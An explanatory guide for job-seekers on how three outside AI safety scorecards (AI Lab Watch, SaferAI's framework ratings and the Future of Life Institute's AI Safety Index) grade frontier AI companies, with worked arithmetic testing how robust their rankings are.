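# Using outside safety scorecards of AI labs to decide where to work

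## What the scorecards are and why job-seekers consult them

AI safety scorecards are published comparisons in which outsiders grade the big AI companies on how they handle the dangers of their products. Three are well known. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, built the website AI Lab Watch. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. People weighing job offers from AI companies read these scorecards because they have few better ways to compare the companies.

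The scorecards cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The group has no fixed membership. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in the summer of 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from a public leaderboard of models and chose nine companies, those six plus the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection. A place on a scorecard is therefore only rough evidence that a company is at the frontier.

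### Judging a company from outside

Someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI and has offers from two of these companies has good reason to care which one is more responsible. 80,000 Hours argues that most jobs at a frontier developer mainly help the company succeed and speed up its progress towards more powerful systems. If so, the value of the work depends heavily on whether the company's success is a good thing. A careless company is more likely to build something dangerous, and can also make carelessness normal across the industry.

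The companies do seem to differ. In July 2026, overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's Index ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But 80,000 Hours point out that all the frontier developers face the same commercial pressure to build more capable AI quickly, which makes their behaviour more similar. For a candidate choosing between two companies near the top of the table, the difference may be fairly small.

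A candidate who asks a lab's employees about it will tend to hear from people who believe in its decisions, since they are more likely to join and to stay. 80,000 Hours expects most employees to be honest about the good they think their work does, but warns that listening to them uncritically gives a biased picture. Former employees may be no freer to talk, so a candidate learns little from hearing no complaints from them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

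Nor can an outsider inspect the company. The Future of Life Institute has staff to gather evidence, a survey that it sends to each company and a panel of seven experts, and even so it has no independent way of verifying what the companies tell it. It has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model and that a thief could use to run it. Safety culture is harder still to see from outside. (On culture, a candidate who has spent a day in interviews and has a friend on the team may know more than the panel does.)

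Many companies do publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Typically the company names some abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models against the thresholds and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches one. Anthropic wrote an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. More companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where leading companies pledged to develop them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that develops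 tests for dangerous abilities in AI, also lists twelve. METR's list includes Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA, but not Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies in the Index.

The companies' frameworks are public, and a company's framework is worth at least skimming before joining. But each company writes its own and can rewrite it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to set danger limits. To compare a dozen such documents, a job-seeker would have to decide which promises matter and check whether each company kept them. Scorecard makers have already done much of that work.

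### Who makes them, and whether they still do

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 on his own, without funding or an organisation behind him. He listed actions AI companies could take to make their systems safer, then searched public information to see what each company had done. He writes on the site's home page that he does this work because he worries that future AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the categories reflect that worry. One covers protecting a model's weights and code from the most capable state hackers. Another covers scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. The site has very little on privacy or misinformation.

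In 2025 he threw out the old content, started again, and announced the result in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. AI Lab Watch's newsletter version, *I made a new safety scorecard*, also introduced AI Safety Claims Analysis, a companion site where he examined the companies' own tests for dangerous abilities. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was publishing such analysis.

Stein-Perlman maintained the new version for only a few months. According to a notice on the home page, he stopped as of September 2025 and might return to the site or hand it to someone else. Neither appears to have happened. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave 15 September 2025 as the date of the site's last update, and 1 September for the companion site. By September 2026 Stein-Perlman's forum profile described his work as prioritization research for philanthropy and listed the scorecard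 under "previously". At the launch he had been looking for an institution to take in the project, but he seems never to have found one, so nobody was responsible for continuing it when he moved to other work.

AI Lab Watch is now a historical record. It is still readable and the detail is still good, but it predates Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute uses the project's tracking of companies' published safety research as evidence for the Index, and adds the research that has come out since.

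SaferAI, which is still active, released its first ratings, of six companies, on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported for TIME that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk and saw the ratings as a stopgap until governments made their own assessments. The governor of California had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI. Campos took his standards from older dangerous industries, arguing that nuclear power and aviation manage risk on very similar principles even though they deal with very different objects. Most of SaferAI's money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, Chow wrote.

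SaferAI's ratings have since come to focus on companies' published safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round that July, in which SaferAI checked the frameworks against 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of all twelve frameworks that December, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. This focus makes SaferAI the most specialised of the three. Its ratings are the most useful for judging the quality of a company's written plan, but they are a weaker guide to whether the company will follow it.

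The AI Safety Index has the most regular schedule. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in November 2024 and further ones in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It describes the Index as biannual, so a fifth edition should be due around the end of 2026. Until it appears, the newest grades don't reflect anything a company has done since 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

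The Index is also the broadest of the three, covering current issues such as user privacy and military use as well as existential risk. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of the 2026 edition's 37 items from the previous edition so that readers can follow a company over time. Independent experts do the grading. In the press material for the first *AI Safety Index* (2024), the institute's president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, said it was meant to give the public a clear picture of where the companies stand.

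The institute is not neutral, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. For someone comparing two offers, this may matter less than it first seems, since a grader who is equally severe with every company still produces a usable ranking. But Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly and leave the safety controls to the businesses that use them. If Mistral is right, the bias affects only some companies and could change the ranking.

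### The advice that sends people there

80,000 Hours are an obvious first source for people who want a career that reduces risks from AI. In their review of jobs at frontier developers, they tell readers to look past company statements to costly signs of intent, such as large expenditures and corporate deals. They recommend AI Lab Watch for comparing the companies' public behavior on safety, and report its ranking, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second, DeepMind third, and Meta and Microsoft far behind.

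This advice is out of date. 80,000 Hours first published the review in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024. On 2 September 2026 the page still described AI Lab Watch as a site that "continually assesses" the companies, almost a year after Stein-Perlman had stopped. Its order of the companies was out of date even before that. On 20 July 2025, while he was still maintaining the site, the columns of the scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025) ran Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, so DeepMind had moved ahead of OpenAI. The sentence in the review most likely describes the original scorecard, which he discarded in 2025.

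80,000 Hours warns that the review may date quickly and gives the order "at the time of this writing", but readers can't tell when that was. Someone choosing between OpenAI and DeepMind would see OpenAI ranked higher, which reverses Stein-Perlman's last ordering but happens to match the July 2026 Index, where OpenAI is second and DeepMind third. The review recommends only one scorecard, which nobody maintains, and doesn't mention the Index or SaferAI's ratings.

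80,000 Hours recommends Holden Karnofsky's article on what AI companies can do to reduce risks, and the review also discloses that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The AI safety field is small, and few people who give advice about these companies have no ties to any of them. Such ties are not evidence that the advice is wrong, but they are a reason a candidate might want several independent opinions.

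### What the makers claim for their scores

Stein-Perlman is the most modest of the three about his scorecard. On the home page he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and calls both the scores and the weights (the share of the total that each item contributes) largely judgment calls. He also says the list of items is incomplete because some important things are hard to measure. When he announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

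A reader then asked why the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, would mean. The percentage measures how much a company has done of what Stein-Perlman thinks it should do, not the probability that the company is safe. Someone who had worked on the site's design added in the same discussion that the numbers show people where to start reading, usually where the companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low. This is probably the best way for a job-seeker to use the site now.

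SaferAI says in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of its first ratings, that it hopes the scores will push companies to improve and that policymakers, investors and businesses that deploy AI models will be able to use them. Job-seekers were not among the users it had in mind. A statement of purpose reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* adds the aim of holding the private companies that shape AI accountable.

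The Index has a public audience, but much of it is aimed at the companies' management. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of recommendations and presents them as ways to raise future scores with relatively modest effort. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies.

All three scorecards grade a company as a whole, and none was built to rank employers. A company's grade can be a poor guide to the team a candidate would join or the manager they would report to. The Index comes closest to addressing employees' concerns. For the Index, the Future of Life Institute assesses the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy and whether staff feel safe reporting a danger, with help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report concerns.

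## How each scorecard produces its grades

Anthropic scored 27% on AI Lab Watch, 34% in an assessment by SaferAI and a C+ in the AI Safety Index. These grades can't be converted into one another because the scorecards use different evidence and measure it against different ideals.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted each criterion and each category. The weights reflect how much an item matters for safety at the moment and how much an outsider can learn from the evidence on it. A topic can therefore have a low weight because it is less important, or because companies reveal too little about it for outsiders to tell them apart.

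Risk assessment has the largest weight (27%). He asked whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and runs uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Scheming risk prevention comes next in this list (21%). He thought a company that can't reliably prevent scheming should at least be ready to catch some of it, especially while its own staff are using the model. Boosting safety research (14%) covers the extreme-risk research a company publishes and the help it gives outside researchers, such as deeper access to its models.

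Misuse prevention and extreme security are weighted at 12% each. Misuse prevention concerns catastrophic misuse by customers who access a model through its API, the interface that lets other software use it. Extreme security covers whether a company will have protection against state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Risk information sharing (8%) covers what a company discloses about incidents, risks and capabilities. Planning (6%) covers whether it has a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

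These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
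| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

To get a company's total, multiply each category score by its weight and add up the results. For Anthropic, the sum runs as follows:

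| Category | Score × weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44 × 0.27 | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3 × 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 68 × 0.14 | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 × 0.12 | 1.44 |
| Extreme security | 3 × 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Risk information sharing | 35 × 0.08 | 2.80 |
| Planning | 14 × 0.06 | 0.84 |
| **Total** | | **27.47** |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 21.4 of Anthropic's 27.5 points. Scheming has the second-largest weight but adds less than one point, because Anthropic scored 3% on it.

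Scheming, misuse and extreme security together account for 45% of the weight, and the highest score any company got in the three was Anthropic's 12% for misuse. This is the main reason the totals are so low. In these categories, Stein-Perlman was asking companies to prepare for models more capable than the ones they had, and he judged that they had hardly started.

Google DeepMind beat Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, but those leads together added only two points to its total, while Anthropic's lead in risk assessment added four. Further down the table, one category can account for almost all of a company's total. Most of Meta's 5% comes from its safety research, and most of xAI's 3% from sharing information about risks.

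Stein-Perlman adjusted some scores before he stopped maintaining the site that September. In the five heaviest categories, none moved by more than five points.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's current scores are in the July 2026 update on its website, but its method is easiest to follow in an earlier assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in full and applies it to twelve companies. The scores below come from the paper's March 2026 version.

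SaferAI's first ratings counted everything the companies had published. SaferAI later narrowed the ratings to the companies' frameworks because companies publish very different amounts, so a wider search could favour the larger ones. A research paper may also describe something a company tried once and dropped. In 2022, for example, Anthropic wrote about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it.

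The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification is about how a company works out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is getting too close to that limit.
- Risk treatment is about protections against theft, misuse and misbehaviour by the model itself.
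- Risk governance is about who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

SaferAI gives the criteria within each dimension very different weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a copy of a SaferAI score sheet from July 2025, shows how the weights multiply. Risk identification makes up 25% of a company's total, known risks make up 40% of risk identification, and half of that 40% depends on whether the framework covers the risks described in the research literature. This criterion is therefore worth 5% of the total (25% × 40% × 50%), while the expertise of outside testers who look for unknown risks is worth about 0.5%. Raising a score from 25% to 75% would add 2.5 points to the total on the first criterion and about 0.25 points on the second.

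SaferAI's researchers give a framework one of seven marks on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% for a partial treatment with few details. A structured approach gets 50% if it has important gaps, and substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. Comprehensive treatment gets 90% and exemplary treatment gets 100%. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought it took more precision to distinguish no mention from a bare mention than to distinguish two middling efforts.

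One criterion, for example, asks whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each area. A company could meet it by naming a number of deaths for biological and chemical risks and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or by describing a scenario it would not tolerate. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

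A company also loses marks for writing "we may consider" instead of "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework is useful to outsiders because it commits a company in advance to how it will respond to a danger, and a company that says only that it "may" act has made no such commitment. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by letting outside auditors check what it does.

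One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency across companies. SaferAI published the reasoning for all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), along with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement. A candidate who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it.

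The results for five of the companies were:

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 11% | 16% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **21%** | **20%** | **16%** | **51%** |

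The overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions. The median across all twelve companies was 18%. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third with 24%.

Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, although Stein-Perlman had rated it far lower. Stelling and colleagues say this is because they focus on written commitments. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional wording. Meta produces less safety research, but that doesn't lower its score here.

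The "peer ceiling" in the last column is the score SaferAI would give a company that matched the highest mark any of the twelve companies received on each criterion, with the criteria weighted as usual. It is 51%, well above Anthropic's leading score of 34%, so even Anthropic could improve a great deal by adopting promises its competitors have already made.

Labs have the most room to improve in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is only 20%. The whole industry is weak in risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28%. OpenAI already scores 28%, so it has almost nothing to gain there by copying others. Even the ceiling is far below full marks, because SaferAI uses standards that older industries have had decades to develop.

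Some of these scores are for documents that the companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta published new frameworks in April 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and xAI were still using their 2025 frameworks when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so only their scores in the table still applied to current documents at that point.

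### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Its staff used the companies' technical reports, research papers and policies, along with safety test results, interviews with executives, and news reports. The news reports were important because they revealed practices that companies had not disclosed.

In April the institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policies, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have published. A company that doesn't answer the survey is at a disadvantage, because the reviewers have less evidence about it and because answering is one of the 37 indicators.

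The indicators belong to six domains:

- Risk assessment looks at the tests a company has actually run on its current flagship models, including tests by outsiders before release.
- Current harms combines results on standard safety tests with privacy, military use and the company's record of serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks has one indicator for each of SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also supplied the evidence it had gathered, but the institute's panel does the scoring.
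- Existential safety covers a company's strategy for controlling far more capable AI, its safety research, its support for outside researchers and its monitoring of models used internally.
- Governance and accountability covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness about how models should behave, reports of incidents, voluntary pledges and lobbying on safety laws.

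The institute gave this evidence to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell (a co-author of the standard AI textbook), Robert Trager (who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford) and Sneha Revanur (the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode). Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. They graded against absolute standards, so a company can't earn a good grade just by being better than its competitors.

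Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. One might care most about whether outsiders tested a model, and another about how rigorous the company's own testing was. This makes the Index much less mechanical than the other two scorecards, and readers can't recalculate a domain grade from the evidence. They also can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

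To combine the grades, the institute converts each letter into a number on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is zero. A plus or minus shifts the number by about 0.3. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C, its domain score would be the average of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, or 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten.

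| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
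| **Overall grade** | 37 | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |
| **Overall score** | | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

The reviewers' comments help explain the grades. On risk assessment, two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research without human help. But none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished.

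For current harms, the reviewers weighed good test results against what had happened to real users. OpenAI did well on the standard tests, but reviewers also considered a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using ChatGPT. Meta's record included a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. xAI received an F after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors.

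Existential safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, and placed them above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. A D+ here reflects that work and isn't a sign that the company has a plan.

Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI is in governance. Reviewers gave companies credit for good whistleblowing policies but marked them down when their conduct didn't match. For example, they cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and employee dissent there over military contracts. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of information on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

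The letter grades in the table are less precise than the scores behind them. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66 because the Future of Life Institute averages the domain scores before rounding them. The institute also seems to round down when it converts a score to a letter. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+, so it got a C, although the Index's written findings still list it as a C+ in one place. In December 2025, OpenAI got a C+ with a score of 2.31, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade.

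## Testing how far a ranking can be trusted

Anthropic comes first on all three scorecards, but the order of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta varies. A reader can use simple arithmetic on the published tables to work out some of the reasons and see which gaps between companies are too small to matter.

### Changing the weights

If a company leads only because of one person's choice of weights, the lead doesn't mean much. The July 2025 table from AI Lab Watch gives these totals under three sets of weights:

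| Weights | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman's own | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| All seven categories equal | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| Scheming, security and planning only | 5% | 10% | 1% |

The bottom row keeps Stein-Perlman's relative weights for the three categories (21, 12 and 6). For DeepMind, that gives (8 × 21 + 5 × 12 + 26 × 6) ÷ 39, or 9.8%.

Equal weights barely change the totals and don't change the order. Someone who judges a company mainly by how it prepares for much more capable AI might prefer the bottom row, where DeepMind is first, though the scores in that row are all very low. For DeepMind to overtake Anthropic on the whole scorecard, the three categories in that row would need about 73% of the weight, and Stein-Perlman gave them 39%.

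DeepMind's second place is less secure. OpenAI would tie with it if information sharing counted for 23% of the total instead of 8%, with the other categories' weights reduced in proportion.

The gap at the top of SaferAI's table is even smaller, with Anthropic leading OpenAI by one point, largely because of its governance score. Halving the weight of governance and sharing the removed weight among the other three dimensions puts OpenAI ahead by 33% to 32%. A candidate should treat the two companies as tied on this scorecard.

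The weights given to different domains matter least in the Index. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic at least as high as OpenAI, and OpenAI at least as high as DeepMind, in all six domains. Counting only governance, or only existential safety, would therefore give the same order, with an occasional tie. Readers can't test the weights inside a domain, though, because each reviewer set their own.

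Changing the weights doesn't help if the criteria are wrong, and a common complaint when Stein-Perlman launched the original site in 2024 was that they were. The longest criticism in the forum discussions came from a commenter called Dan H. He is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, because he wrote as a member of its staff and mentioned a bill it had co-sponsored.

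Hendrycks thought the criteria put too much weight on rogue AI and too little on biological risks. In one category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) as for red-teaming, which he considered much easier to assess. He objected to points for voluntary commitments because companies can easily break them. The security scores seemed backwards to him, since large technology companies have far more experience protecting valuable assets than startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted companies to be scored on their behavior towards safety legislation, where he had seen big differences between them.

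Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback, said he disagreed on some of the facts, and offered to consider writing a detailed reply if readers wanted one. He mostly agreed about security, and told another commenter that he also had the impression that Google's was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but had trouble capturing this with objective criteria and public information. When a reader asked for a way to try different weights, he made a spreadsheet of the scores.

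Some of this had changed by the 2025 version. DeepMind got the highest security score, though only 5%, and Microsoft still got 0% despite its large cloud business. Scheming still had almost twice the weight of misuse, and no category covered legislation. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons would do better to ignore the total and look at misuse prevention, where Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind.

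### Checking what each group measured

SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while Stein-Perlman and the Future of Life Institute's panel both put DeepMind well ahead. Different weights can't explain this, because DeepMind beat Meta in all seven of Stein-Perlman's categories and would stay ahead however they were weighted.

SaferAI's focus on written commitments explains part of it. Meta got the highest mark of the twelve companies for risk modelling (41%), and Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues see the rankings as complementary because each covers a different part of what a company does.

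That can't be the whole explanation, because the Index's panel also grades frameworks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's four dimensions and gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The two groups graded the same kind of document under the same headings at about the same time, and still disagreed. SaferAI's strictness about optional wording may explain some of the gap.

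Corporate sustainability ratings have a similar problem. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied why rating agencies disagree about the same company, and found that differences in measurement contributed most to the disagreement and differences in weights least. The Meta and DeepMind reversal fits that pattern.

A framework is also only a promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and doesn't keep them, and underrate one that does good work but writes little down. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where companies usually report them. xAI had also included specific danger thresholds in a draft of the framework, then removed them from the final version. Grok 4 had already passed the draft's thresholds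 for hacking ability.

A high score also doesn't mean that a commitment is good. A company can get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an audit and then choosing a weak auditor. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies ought to publicly document the practices on the paper's list, and that a low score is therefore still a fair criticism of the framework.

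SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework raises another doubt. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic's 49%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in footnotes. SaferAI's advice may have improved the framework, or G42 may have learned the criteria in advance and written to them. The score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Reading changes between editions

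The overall Index scores for the top three companies, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), are:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The biggest change is OpenAI's 0.78-point rise between the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index and the July 2025 edition. DeepMind's score rose too, but OpenAI overtook it. The institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), credits this partly to OpenAI's greater transparency, its newly published whistleblowing policy and the information it shared for the Index. A published whistleblowing policy is useful to staff, but answering a questionnaire gives reviewers more to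 assess without making the company safer.

Answering the survey may raise a company's score, but Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists responses for that edition from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and none from the other four companies. Google DeepMind answered the next survey and gained 0.32 points. Meta answered for the July 2026 edition after skipping the previous one and gained 0.22, while xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52.

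This looks like a reward for disclosure, but the companies were also changing in other ways. Meta, for instance, had published a more detailed framework, and OpenAI gained 0.21 points between July and December 2025 although it had answered both surveys. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in governance and from a C to a D in information sharing, two domains where a missing survey response is likely to hurt. A candidate considering xAI should find out how much of the fall came from worse conduct and how much from not answering the survey.

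Small changes in a company's score mean very little. If one of three reviewers lowers a company's grade in a domain from a C+ to a C, its domain score falls by 0.1 and its overall score by less than 0.02. Two such decisions would be enough to explain the 0.03-point fall that took OpenAI's overall grade from a C+ to a C in July 2026.

Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 had also left the panel, and one new member had joined. The Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. It accepts that reviewers can't be fully consistent while they are free to set their own weights.

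A steady total can hide larger changes in the domain grades. Five of OpenAI's six domain grades moved between the two editions. For example, its current harms grade rose from a C- to a C, while its risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+. Anthropic's risk assessment grade fell by the same amount. Both companies' testing may have gotten worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework is harder to interpret. It rose from a C+ to a B- in the July 2026 edition, even though reviewers in that edition criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitment. One wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

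The new framework does contain improvements. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that although Anthropic turned some of its future security requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, it kept its existing protections and promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive after studying it. They also point out that the old pause commitment let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't taking similar measures. A reviewer who already considered the commitment weak might not have deducted much for its loss.

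The rise may also be smaller than it looks from the letter grades. If the institute rounds domain scores down, as it seems to do with overall scores, a move from 2.65 to 2.70 would turn a C+ into a B-. A change of reviewers could raise the score that much even if the framework stayed the same. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the individual grades. For someone who cares about the pause commitment in particular, the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grade.

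### Counting independent sources

The makers of the three scorecards share material, so when all three rank the same company first, that is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. In July 2025 the Index included SaferAI's framework grades, as Hardin noted, so anyone who checked one against the other was partly counting the same judgment twice. The institute's panel has since taken over the grading, but it still uses material from SaferAI for frameworks and from Stein-Perlman for one of the four indicators in existential safety. If reviewers weighted those four indicators equally, about 21% of a company's overall score would come from areas where the institute uses material from SaferAI or Stein-Perlman.

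The field is small, so there are other connections too. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, for example, supplies some of the test results in the Index.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company can have sensible reasons for not signing an advocacy group's statement, so endorsing it is a questionable measure of openness.

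Neither indicator is likely to change the order at the top. If the indicators in the domain are weighted equally, these two together would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. Raising a company from an F to an A on both would add only 0.13 points to its score, and OpenAI leads DeepMind by 0.27.

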